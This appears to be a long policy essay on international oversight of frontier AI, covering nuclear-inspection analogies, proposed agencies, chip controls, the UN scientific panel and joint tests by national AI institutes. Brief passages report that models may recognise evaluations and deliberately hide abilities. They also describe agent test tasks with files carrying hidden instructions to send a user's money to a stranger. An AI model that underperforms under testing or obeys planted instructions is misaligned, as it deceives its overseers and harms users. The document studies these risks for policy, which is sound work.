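- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, deals mainly with American law. The US testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Abroad, the network of national institutes could eventually help governments to judge whether developers are implementing agreed safeguards.
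- Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, dated 8 June, want an international organisation that coordinates the leading AI efforts. It should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".
- Altman's article in the Financial Times on 1 July proposes a US-led forum that sets standards and analyses capabilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that join and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

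An organisation that can slow frontier development needs far more authority than one that shares methods and analyses risks. The June and July texts do not explain how one body would acquire both roles, or whether OpenAI still wants the power to restrict deployment that it proposed in 2023.

They also leave open whether China would be a member. The 2023 essay and the plan of 8 June name no members. The blueprint of 2 June calls for "democratic nations" to cooperate and for tighter American controls on chip exports, which are aimed largely at China. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called for a global approach "built on democratic values" and did not mention China. Lehane's spoken answer in May is still the clearest invitation to China.

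In September OpenAI released proposed international standards, which *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) connects with talks between the United States and China. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that Altman recently described three possible futures to his staff, one of them an agency like the IAEA that would depend on cooperation with China. OpenAI's leadership has not settled on an agency, but the company intends to choose a position within the next year.

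Altman's article also draws on the Cold War, when the IAEA policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals. This precedent shows that bitter rivals can support a common inspectorate. But the IAEA did not inspect those arsenals, and the NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Frontier models are in the leading states, so an AI agency would have to start with the kind of state that the nuclear system largely exempts.

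### Belfield's five phases

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the most detailed version of the idea in September 2024 and put it online in 2025. His International AI Agency would develop safeguard standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would monitor firms and data centres directly, whereas the IAIO would certify jurisdictions, though Belfield sees this as a difference of degree. He wants the agency to promote frontier AI and make it safe, not to prevent its development.

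He assumes that progress will keep depending on more and more computation. On that trend, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, with tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Only five to ten companies could then afford to compete, and an agency could monitor them all.

Belfield divides the route into five phases, each building on the one before. Governments have carried out much of phase 1 and begun phase 2. Phase 3 has stalled, and no international body has started on phase 4 or 5.

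**Phase 1: evaluations by national institutes.** During 2025 the institutes would test GPT-5 and its competitors, especially for abilities that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Belfield hoped the results would also answer critics who said states did not agree on the danger. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that the American and British institutes have assessed the capabilities of the company's models and its safeguards against biological misuse, and that this work led to concrete improvements. This is good evidence that the institutes can do useful work, but weaker evidence that their results will persuade other governments. Belfield expected the institutes to share their findings with partners and probably the public, but the US centre has stopped publishing its research.

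In phase 2, the institutes would work as a network, exchanging data, testing models together and perhaps specialising, with one working on biology and another on the inner workings of models. If they agreed on the steps for a good virology evaluation, and each country wrote those steps into its own rules, they would create an international standard without a treaty. Companies might welcome this because it would save them from providing the same access in a dozen different ways. The network has existed since November 2024, but OpenAI still describes mutual recognition of evidence as something the institutes could do in future.

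**Phase 3: safeguards agreed at the AI summits.** At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments planned to identify the levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards, and sixteen companies promised to publish their own capability thresholds and what they would do on reaching them. Belfield hoped that later summits would turn these promises into common standards, with a permanent secretariat to follow up on them. But *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting in February as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. This shift suits the promotional half of the dual mandate but does not advance the safeguards. In September, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that governments had still not agreed on binding limits with an independent body to enforce them, which more than 200 public figures had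 called for by the end of the year.

**Phase 4: monitoring compliance.** The agency would begin by reviewing documents. For example, if a company's published policy requires a certain level of cybersecurity once its models can help with bioweapons, the agency would check whether the company had reached that capability and whether its security was then at the promised level. It would also check that the company had notified its government of a new model and had given outside evaluators access. Later it would try cryptographic methods that monitor chips remotely without revealing what they compute. According to the same report by The Next Web, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, is still asking for independent verification to replace self-reporting, and industry has resisted this more consistently than anything else he has asked for.

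Phase 5 is the inspection of data centres, which Belfield would limit to the largest sites. Inspectors might pick chips or racks at random and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features. He regards this as a distant goal, and history supports him. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and when the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, each relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies have similar secrets to protect.

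Belfield differs from Lehane on China. He sees the advantage of having every leading state in one forum, but he thinks that general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fear of espionage could prevent it. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely. Such an agency could keep allies from undercutting one another on safety, but it would not help rivals like A and B in the opening example, because one of them would be outside it.

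### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

The IAEA is supported by the NPT, and Belfield proposes a counterpart to that treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, to support his own agency. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A state that returned to compliance could buy them again. The IAIO proposal would also use trade restrictions, but they would apply to every product with uncertified AI in its supply chain. Belfield's would apply only to the most advanced AI chips, which he estimates make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made.

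He gives two reasons why states would take the threat seriously. First, chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Second, very few firms can make them. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, always in the United States or an allied country.

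The agreement would build on existing export controls. First, manufacturers would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Then each holder would become responsible for passing the chip on properly, and auditors would make random checks. Next, chips would carry security features, one of which could confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so if the chip is 8,000 km further away than its owner claims, the reply will arrive at least a twentieth of a second late. Exporters would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last step.

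Belfield admits several drawbacks. The agreement would encourage smuggling and push excluded states to make their own chips or train models with fewer. Like the NPT, it would divide states into those allowed a powerful technology and those denied it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective frontier regulation when he wrote, might resent it. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, although Belfield replies that existing controls cut China off altogether, while his agreement would offer it a way back. He judged in 2024 that China was years if not decades from a chip supply chain to match the West's. If China builds one sooner, exporters would lose most of their influence over the rival that concerns them most.

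### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec examines the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in more detail than many arguments about it, which compare nuclear technology and AI in general terms. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each in model development and in computing hardware. She considers how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether one country could introduce it alone, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start.

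Tools that measure radioactivity or fissile material cannot be applied directly to AI, but several others do not depend on such measurements. Krawec rates the feasibility of three examples as high, medium and low.

The IAEA's database of open sources receives the high rating. Twice a day, software collects news, government publications, company announcements, research articles and social media posts, tags them by country and facility, and ranks their likely relevance. An analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding each entry. A version for AI could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

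Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report quarterly when the rules require only an annual report. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add incident reports, summaries of the computation they use and detailed results from attempts to break their safeguards. But a company chooses what to include and can stop reporting at any time.

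The itemised inventory, the part of the IAEA system that the fuel plant example relied on, gets the low mark. Its equivalent for AI would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec finds the idea sound, but it requires an authority that can compel companies to submit the list, and none exists.

Krawec's marks therefore measure what people could do now, without an agency. They are a poor guide to how much a tool would achieve once an agency existed, and they rest on her judgement, since nobody has yet tried the AI versions. For B, the order of usefulness may be almost the reverse. A public database might reveal that A had bought many chips, but A would be unlikely to announce that its model could help to make a pathogen. More broadly, Krawec recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and independent measurements,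 as the IAEA does. She also suggests starting with an international research programme on verification, perhaps under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, before attempting a treaty.

### What inspectors could not do in Iran, Syria and Russia

Watson, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2023, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. Belfield replies that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Particular cases are more informative than either verdict. Wasil examines three, one involving the IAEA and two involving the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure and can start a special inspection within 12 hours of giving notice.

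Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Iranian whistleblowers exposed it, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken the NPT. The agency reported Iran to the Security Council, sanctions followed, and negotiations led to a deal that took effect in 2016. Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections, and other states lifted sanctions. In 2018 the first Trump administration withdrew from the deal, partly on the grounds that its inspections were too weak, and restored American sanctions.

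So the inspectors could establish the facts once they knew where to look, but they needed outsiders to tell them where. Material accounting covers only the sites that a state declares. An AI agency that counted chips at declared data centres would have the same weakness and would need intelligence, leaks and export records to find chips held elsewhere.

The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after inspectors found that it had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia supported Syria in the Security Council, and its veto blocked stricter measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and the United States imposed sanctions, but the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

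Wasil concludes that inspection gives governments valuable information, but that enforcement still depends on what the great powers want. This is a more serious problem for AI than it was for Iran, because the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so either could block a penalty if an agency reported it. Belfield's chip agreement would avoid the Council, because exporters could stop selling as soon as the agency reported a breach. But it would put little pressure on the United States, whose own companies design the leading chips.

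Brundage, writing in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran, supports an IAEA for AI and thinks the world may eventually need one to hold everyone to basic standards. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but those findings did not prevent the war. He thinks the crisis might not have happened if the earlier deal with Iran had survived. If he is right, the political agreement is at least as important as the inspectorate.

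He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can observe large-scale enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. In AI, an agency might track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but it would struggle with the top hundred. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing automated research.

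The other difficulty is time. The Iran deal aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, so that diplomats would have time to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks a dangerous change in an AI system might take only hours, minutes or seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If so, an annual review like the IAEA's would come too late. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help monitor such changes, but does not claim to know whether they would work.

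### Weighing uranium and counting chips

Any inspectorate would face most of these problems. A more specific objection to the nuclear analogy is that uranium is a physical substance and a model is software. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and physicists know roughly how much of it a bomb requires. But an evaluator has to infer a model's abilities from its answers to a limited number of tests.

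Belfield concedes the point for the finished model but not for its training. A frontier training run needs scarce chips, an enormous building and as much electricity as a city. He compares training to enriching uranium in centrifuges, which inspectors can also monitor while it happens. OpenAI had likewise suggested in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use could make an agency workable. Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because the most advanced chips depend on TSMC and on ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them, while nine countries have nuclear weapons.

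The reply is good but limited. Suppose inspectors find 100,000 chips in A's only large data centre, and each chip can sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. In 90 days the site can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. B then knows, whatever A's officials say, that A cannot have trained a model there with ten times that many operations in that time. That may be all B needs to know to check whether A has kept to a compute threshold.

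Counting chips is not enough to enforce a capability threshold. The same 100,000 chips could be used to train one very large model or thirty smaller ones, or to answer customers' questions for the whole period. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can count the centrifuges and then measure the uranium they produce, but a data centre produces a model, which someone still has to test.

Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much harder to justify if developers made significant gains in efficiency or learned to spread a training run across many smaller sites.

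## A commission, a standards body, a shared developer or a research project: the four models of Ho and colleagues

The IAIO and Belfield's agency each combine several jobs, such as setting standards and checking that others meet them. Ho and colleagues had separated these jobs in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, published in July 2023. They list eight functions that international bodies might perform for advanced AI and assign them to four model organisations. The eleven authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Among them were Trager, who published the IAIO proposal a month later, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

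| Function | Proposed body | International efforts in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | AI Safety Project | Exploratory British and American plans |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | Early work by the OECD, the G7 and others |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
| Distribute AI and enable access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative | Little |
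| Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Early work by international standards bodies |
| Support the implementation of standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Little |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Little |
| Control inputs such as chips | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Export controls |

Ho and colleagues place certification under monitoring compliance, which they define as conducting audits or evaluations and issuing certificates or licences. Researchers at the Safety Project would also evaluate models, but only to learn about them. The Governance Organization is the only one of the four bodies that would use tests to check whether rules had been followed.

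Ho and colleagues also mark which functions would serve which goals. For managing geopolitical risks, they give a plain "yes" only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, and a "no" to building consensus. This implies that A and B would not stop suspecting each other just because their scientists agreed about the dangers of AI.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission would bring experts together to assess the evidence on advanced AI and publish a common scientific position. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Other precedents are a similar body on biodiversity and the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. Governments would set up the Commission. Its main decision-making bodies would have broad geographic representation, and its working groups would be made up mostly of scientists.

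If scientists agree that some models could help a novice to make a pathogen, and A, B and a hundred other states accept this, those states have a reason to write a standard together. But the Commission could not certify A's model. Suppose B asks it whether that model is dangerous. Its experts can report that three of five published studies found that earlier models gave useful help, and that those three had the better methods. They can't run the new model, because A has not given it to them. They might still publish an opinion that the model is probably dangerous, but A could ignore it without losing a certificate or anything else.

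Ho and colleagues doubt that the Commission would always reach agreement. Scientists had done relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI by 2023, whereas the 234 scientists from 66 states who wrote a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Governments might also press the experts for convenient conclusions, and the experts would have no established discipline comparable to climate science to help them resist. Broad membership would make the Commission more legitimate but could make meaningful consensus harder. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting its remit, perhaps by adopting the IPCC's aim of informing policy without prescribing it. They also suggest that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

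### The UN's scientific panel

Governments have since supported both a less formal panel and a full UN body. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to advise the experts, who had full discretion over the text.

The UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board that wrote the brief on verification. Its mandate, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel produces one summary report a year, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it may not cover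 military matters. The resolution gives it no power to test a model or make a developer supply one.

The Panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity from February 2026 to February 2029. More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The General Assembly then appointed everyone the Secretary-General recommended. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China each have two members, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

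The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. When the list of members came before it in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and strongly objected to the Panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States thus opposed a body that has no power to inspect, and because the Panel lacks that power, China's vote for it is little evidence of whether China would accept inspectors.

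#### What the Panel found about evaluation

The Panel took three months to write its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which came out on 1 July. The report describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped and the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic". Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some companies have held back models that exceeded a risk threshold, but they set those thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them.

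The tests also have technical weaknesses. A model may have memorised the answers to public questions during training. Many tests have also become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. When several models score almost perfectly, evaluators cannot tell from the test which is the most capable. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It could then hide a dangerous ability, whether or not someone had instructed it to.

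AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to assess. The Panel thinks evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. It recommends more realistic test environments, although these cost more to build than question-and-answer tests and few organisations have invested enough in them. It also recommends monitoring models after release and developing methods to detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity. Independent evaluators could use those methods on a closed model only if its developer gave them deeper access.

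The Panel contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, which undergo independent assessment. It warns that without similar assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". This comes close to an argument for a certifier, but the Panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend one. It instead suggests a UN-based platform for continuing dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, which would need far less authority than a certifier. Two months later, the 22 leaders called for a further UN institution.

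These findings add political weight to the criticism of current testing, but they do not independently confirm it. The *Preliminary Report*'s warning about developers' goodwill cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chaired.

The Panel also depends on developers for some of its facts. It reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and cites Anthropic's own announcement. It also cites engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, on how advanced models helped raise Mozilla's security fixes from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The Mozilla figures are better evidence because they come from people who had to fix the flaws, but the Panel could still only pass on what Anthropic and Mozilla had published.

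The Panel cannot yet give a confident answer to the question that divides A and B. It reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but says the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. If A released a model before then, B might have to wait months for the Panel to mention it, and even then the Panel would rely on other people's tests.

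#### Science and politics

Ho and colleagues' worry about politics has also proved reasonable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between science and government "fragile". Scientists need freedom from political influence, but governments won't use assessments that ignore political realities.

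The Panel's members had full discretion over their report, whereas governments review and approve key IPCC documents line by line. A's government can therefore say that it never accepted the Panel's findings. The Panel also depends on outside money, because the resolution provides for its staff only "within existing resources". Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed to the first report.

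Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks this apparent attempt at neutrality is itself political because it obscures who is accountable. His criticism of the definition is fair, but the Panel is direct about the companies' control over testing in its pages on evaluation.

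### The Frontier AI Collaborative

An organisation with its own frontier models would depend less on what developers publish. The Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies that developed or acquired advanced AI and shared it with countries the market serves poorly. Its precedents include Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Ho and colleagues also cite the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, an international body proposed after the Second World War to control dangerous nuclear technology.

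The Collaborative might also ease rivalry between states, because a country that fell behind would have less to fear if a neutral coalition had powerful AI. The Collaborative could offer its technology only to states that accepted safety rules, which would give it leverage even though it issued no certificates.

Evaluation would be a secondary activity for the Collaborative. Its experts could study dangerous abilities in its own models to get a head start on threats from other systems. Ho and colleagues also imagine using its AI to help monitor compliance with regulations. But tests of its own models would reveal little about A's, and if the Collaborative judged A's model, A could object to being judged by a competitor.

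Ho and colleagues doubt that access to AI would be enough to help poorer countries, many of which lack infrastructure, training and local businesses that could use it. Sharing the most capable systems could also spread dangerous ones. A model that can find and repair weaknesses in a power grid's software can help someone attack the grid too. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that had joined a governance regime.

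Cost has become a larger obstacle since 2023. According to the *Preliminary Report*, the capital spending of five large American technology companies reached an annual rate of about $650 billion in early 2026. The Panel thinks developing AI may now require coalitions of countries or other major partners. Ho and colleagues had suggested a cheaper option, in which the Collaborative would buy access to existing developers' models. But those developers could then decide which models to offer and how closely the Collaborative's experts could examine them.

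### The AI Safety Project

The AI Safety Project would gather leading experts and give them computing power, engineers and, by agreement with developers, access to advanced models. The experts would study how to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse, and how to measure its dangerous abilities. Its precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international nuclear fusion project.

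Ho and colleagues expect that governments such as those of the United States and Britain would start the Project together with leading AI companies and civil society groups. They would want a broad membership in the long run, so that developers around the world recognised and used its research. But that would make access to models harder to negotiate, because each additional participant might copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. The Project could restrict its membership, divide up sensitive information and control how researchers use the models. Ho and colleagues also worry that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the systems, where they may do their best work. Joint appointments could reduce that problem.

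The access researchers need depends on their work. In 2023 Ho and colleagues thought that people could effectively develop evaluations and do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave, through an API. An API lets people send questions to a model and receive its answers without holding the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but they may not need those of the newest and most sensitive model.

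The UN Panel's findings make API access look less adequate. If A's model recognises a virology test and deliberately gives poor answers, a researcher using the API sees a low score and may conclude that the model is weak in virology. Someone who can examine the model's internal activity is more likely to notice the deception, though current methods don't guarantee it. Practising on an older model may not help much either if only the newest one recognises the test.

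Ho and colleagues consider the Safety Project an obvious partner for the Commission. Together, the two bodies could run experiments to fill gaps in the published research. But they would still depend on developers for access to models, and they would have no certificate to withhold from developers that refused.

### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

The Governance Organization could try to make access mandatory. It would set standards for the most advanced models, help states adopt those standards and perhaps monitor compliance. It could be purely intergovernmental or include other parties, and it might work with industry groups on monitoring.

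An international agency would not need to monitor anyone for some purposes. If states only want to spare companies from conflicting national rules, common standards and technical help may be enough. Monitoring becomes important when a state can gain by breaking the rules, for example by letting its own developers skip an expensive virology test that their foreign competitors have to run.

The monitoring could be more or less intrusive. States could report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, but they would then have to rely on one another's word. The organisation could examine their laws and sometimes their enforcement, as the FATF and ICAO do. The IAIO is a detailed version of this approach. The organisation could also detect and inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become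 harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

#### Where the tests could come from

A Governance Organization needs tests that give consistent results when different evaluators use them, and the Safety Project could supply them. For example, its researchers might try a virology test on models from several developers and check whether the models with high scores also give novices useful help. They could publish the procedure but keep the questions secret. The Governance Organization could then adopt the procedure, set a score that models must stay below and require regulators to use the test. Regulators or the organisation's own evaluators would test new models, while the Project's researchers worked on a replacement for when the test went out of date.

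A good reason to keep these bodies separate is that a developer may be willing to lend a model to scientists who want to improve a test, but less so if they could use the results to take away its licence. Even so, the Governance Organization would have to defend tests it had not designed, and a developer that failed one could dispute the Project's methods.

#### Members, speed and scope

International standards take a long time to negotiate, while AI can change quickly and unpredictably. Ho and colleagues would accept a smaller group of countries for urgent risks, but they warn that such a group might find it harder to recruit others later. They leave open how an organisation could be both legitimate and effective.

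Ho and colleagues consider several ways to attract members. Many states follow FATF standards without being members because they think it serves their interests. An AI body could also offer money, technical help, computing power or the Collaborative's technology. Members could refuse AI from uncertified countries. Ho and colleagues compare this with closing airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification, but the comparison overstates how strict aviation is, because the FAA's penalties are milder.

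Rivals may still refuse to join because they fear that others will cheat undetected or that inspectors will learn state secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might allow closer inspection of large training runs without revealing those secrets. They note that states have often failed to agree on verification, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

The organisation would also have to decide which models to cover, since billions of people already use AI. Research cited by Ho and colleagues suggests the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more developers could afford it. If the organisation kept monitoring everyone who reached that level, it might soon have too many developers to watch. If it instead monitored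 only the newest and most capable models, it would stop checking models as dangerous as those it had once licensed.

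## A network of national testing institutes

Governments might get much of what Ho and colleagues wanted from a Governance Organization without founding one. Several states already have national testing institutes, which could test models at home, agree on common methods and accept one another's results. In the case of A and B, scientists at A's institute would give A's model a virology test that the two institutes had designed together. B's government would treat the score as if its own scientists had produced it. A would not have to admit B's inspectors to its laboratories or send the model's weights abroad.

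Nine countries and the European Union have built a network of testing institutes that does part of what an international agency would do. The institutes have designed tests together and run them on the same models, but they have not agreed to rely on one another's results.

### Members, name and programme

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to form it in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* records that they first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as the first chair. According to a NIST fact sheet, the members announced a mission statement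 there, along with a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, and the results of a first joint test.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025) point out in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the new name omits the word "safety". The US institute had already dropped the word from its own name.

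The network now focuses on the science of evaluation. According to the AI Security Institute, the network's members held workshops in San Diego with researchers and companies to find out where they agreed about testing methods. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. The AI Security Institute's account of that meeting (2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024.

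China is not a member, so the network's record is much better evidence of how well partners can test together than of how well rivals would.

### The joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later ones as of October 2026. The exercises are the closest thing so far to a trial of international evaluation, although the institutes cared more about learning how to test together than about the scores.

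#### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public tests: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about given passages; and MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for current models, but thought them good enough for a trial run. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices, such as the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

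The main lesson was that small differences in method can change a result, as TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported. Although the teams had the same model and questions and no reason to mislead one another, they had to record their test settings before they could compare scores sensibly. The American testers, who ran the multilingual part, also found that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

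#### The multilingual exercise

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise and presented it in Paris in February 2025, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The main part of the exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores.

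The automatic scorer disagreed with the annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In Kiswahili the results of the two tested models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Some answers began with a disclaimer but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

Japan and Australia also ran their own tests, with Australia testing in Mandarin. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), analyses nine languages separately, including Cantonese and Telugu. A second part of the exercise covered cybersecurity. The British institute ran those tests, and France supplied a benchmark it had developed internally.

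#### The agent exercise

By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing AI agents. Nine members took part, all except the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

For the first part, the institutes assembled 156 tasks in English, translated them into eight other languages and built simulated tools for the agents to use. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as opening a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed these if it did the job and ignored the instruction.

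Singapore ran two models, which the report does not name. The larger, closed-weight model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model passed 14% to 35%. These rates are well below those in the multilingual exercise, though the tasks and models were different.

Two other AI models judged the agents' actions and disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

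A pass did not always mean an agent was safe. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian analysts think it was worse at carrying out hidden instructions written in Farsi, and they expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves. A regulator who certified the model on that score would be relying on a weakness that the developer was probably trying to fix.

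In the cybersecurity part, testers from the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia ran two open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and on Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. They started with a common set-up that gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle, and then each institute varied different settings. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process helped it solve almost no extra puzzles. Temperature affected the results for one of the two models. This is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the report's list of key findings, an error that would be serious in a certificate.

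Faults in the tests also affected the scores. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the model had to open, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these problems, but the testers may have underestimated what the two models could do.

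### How far would two institutes disagree?

In the multilingual exercise, and in the fraud and leakage part of the agent exercise, Singapore ran the main tests in every language. In the cybersecurity part, the three institutes agreed on a common baseline and then divided the variations among themselves. The published scores therefore mostly compare models, languages and settings, and seldom compare institutes.

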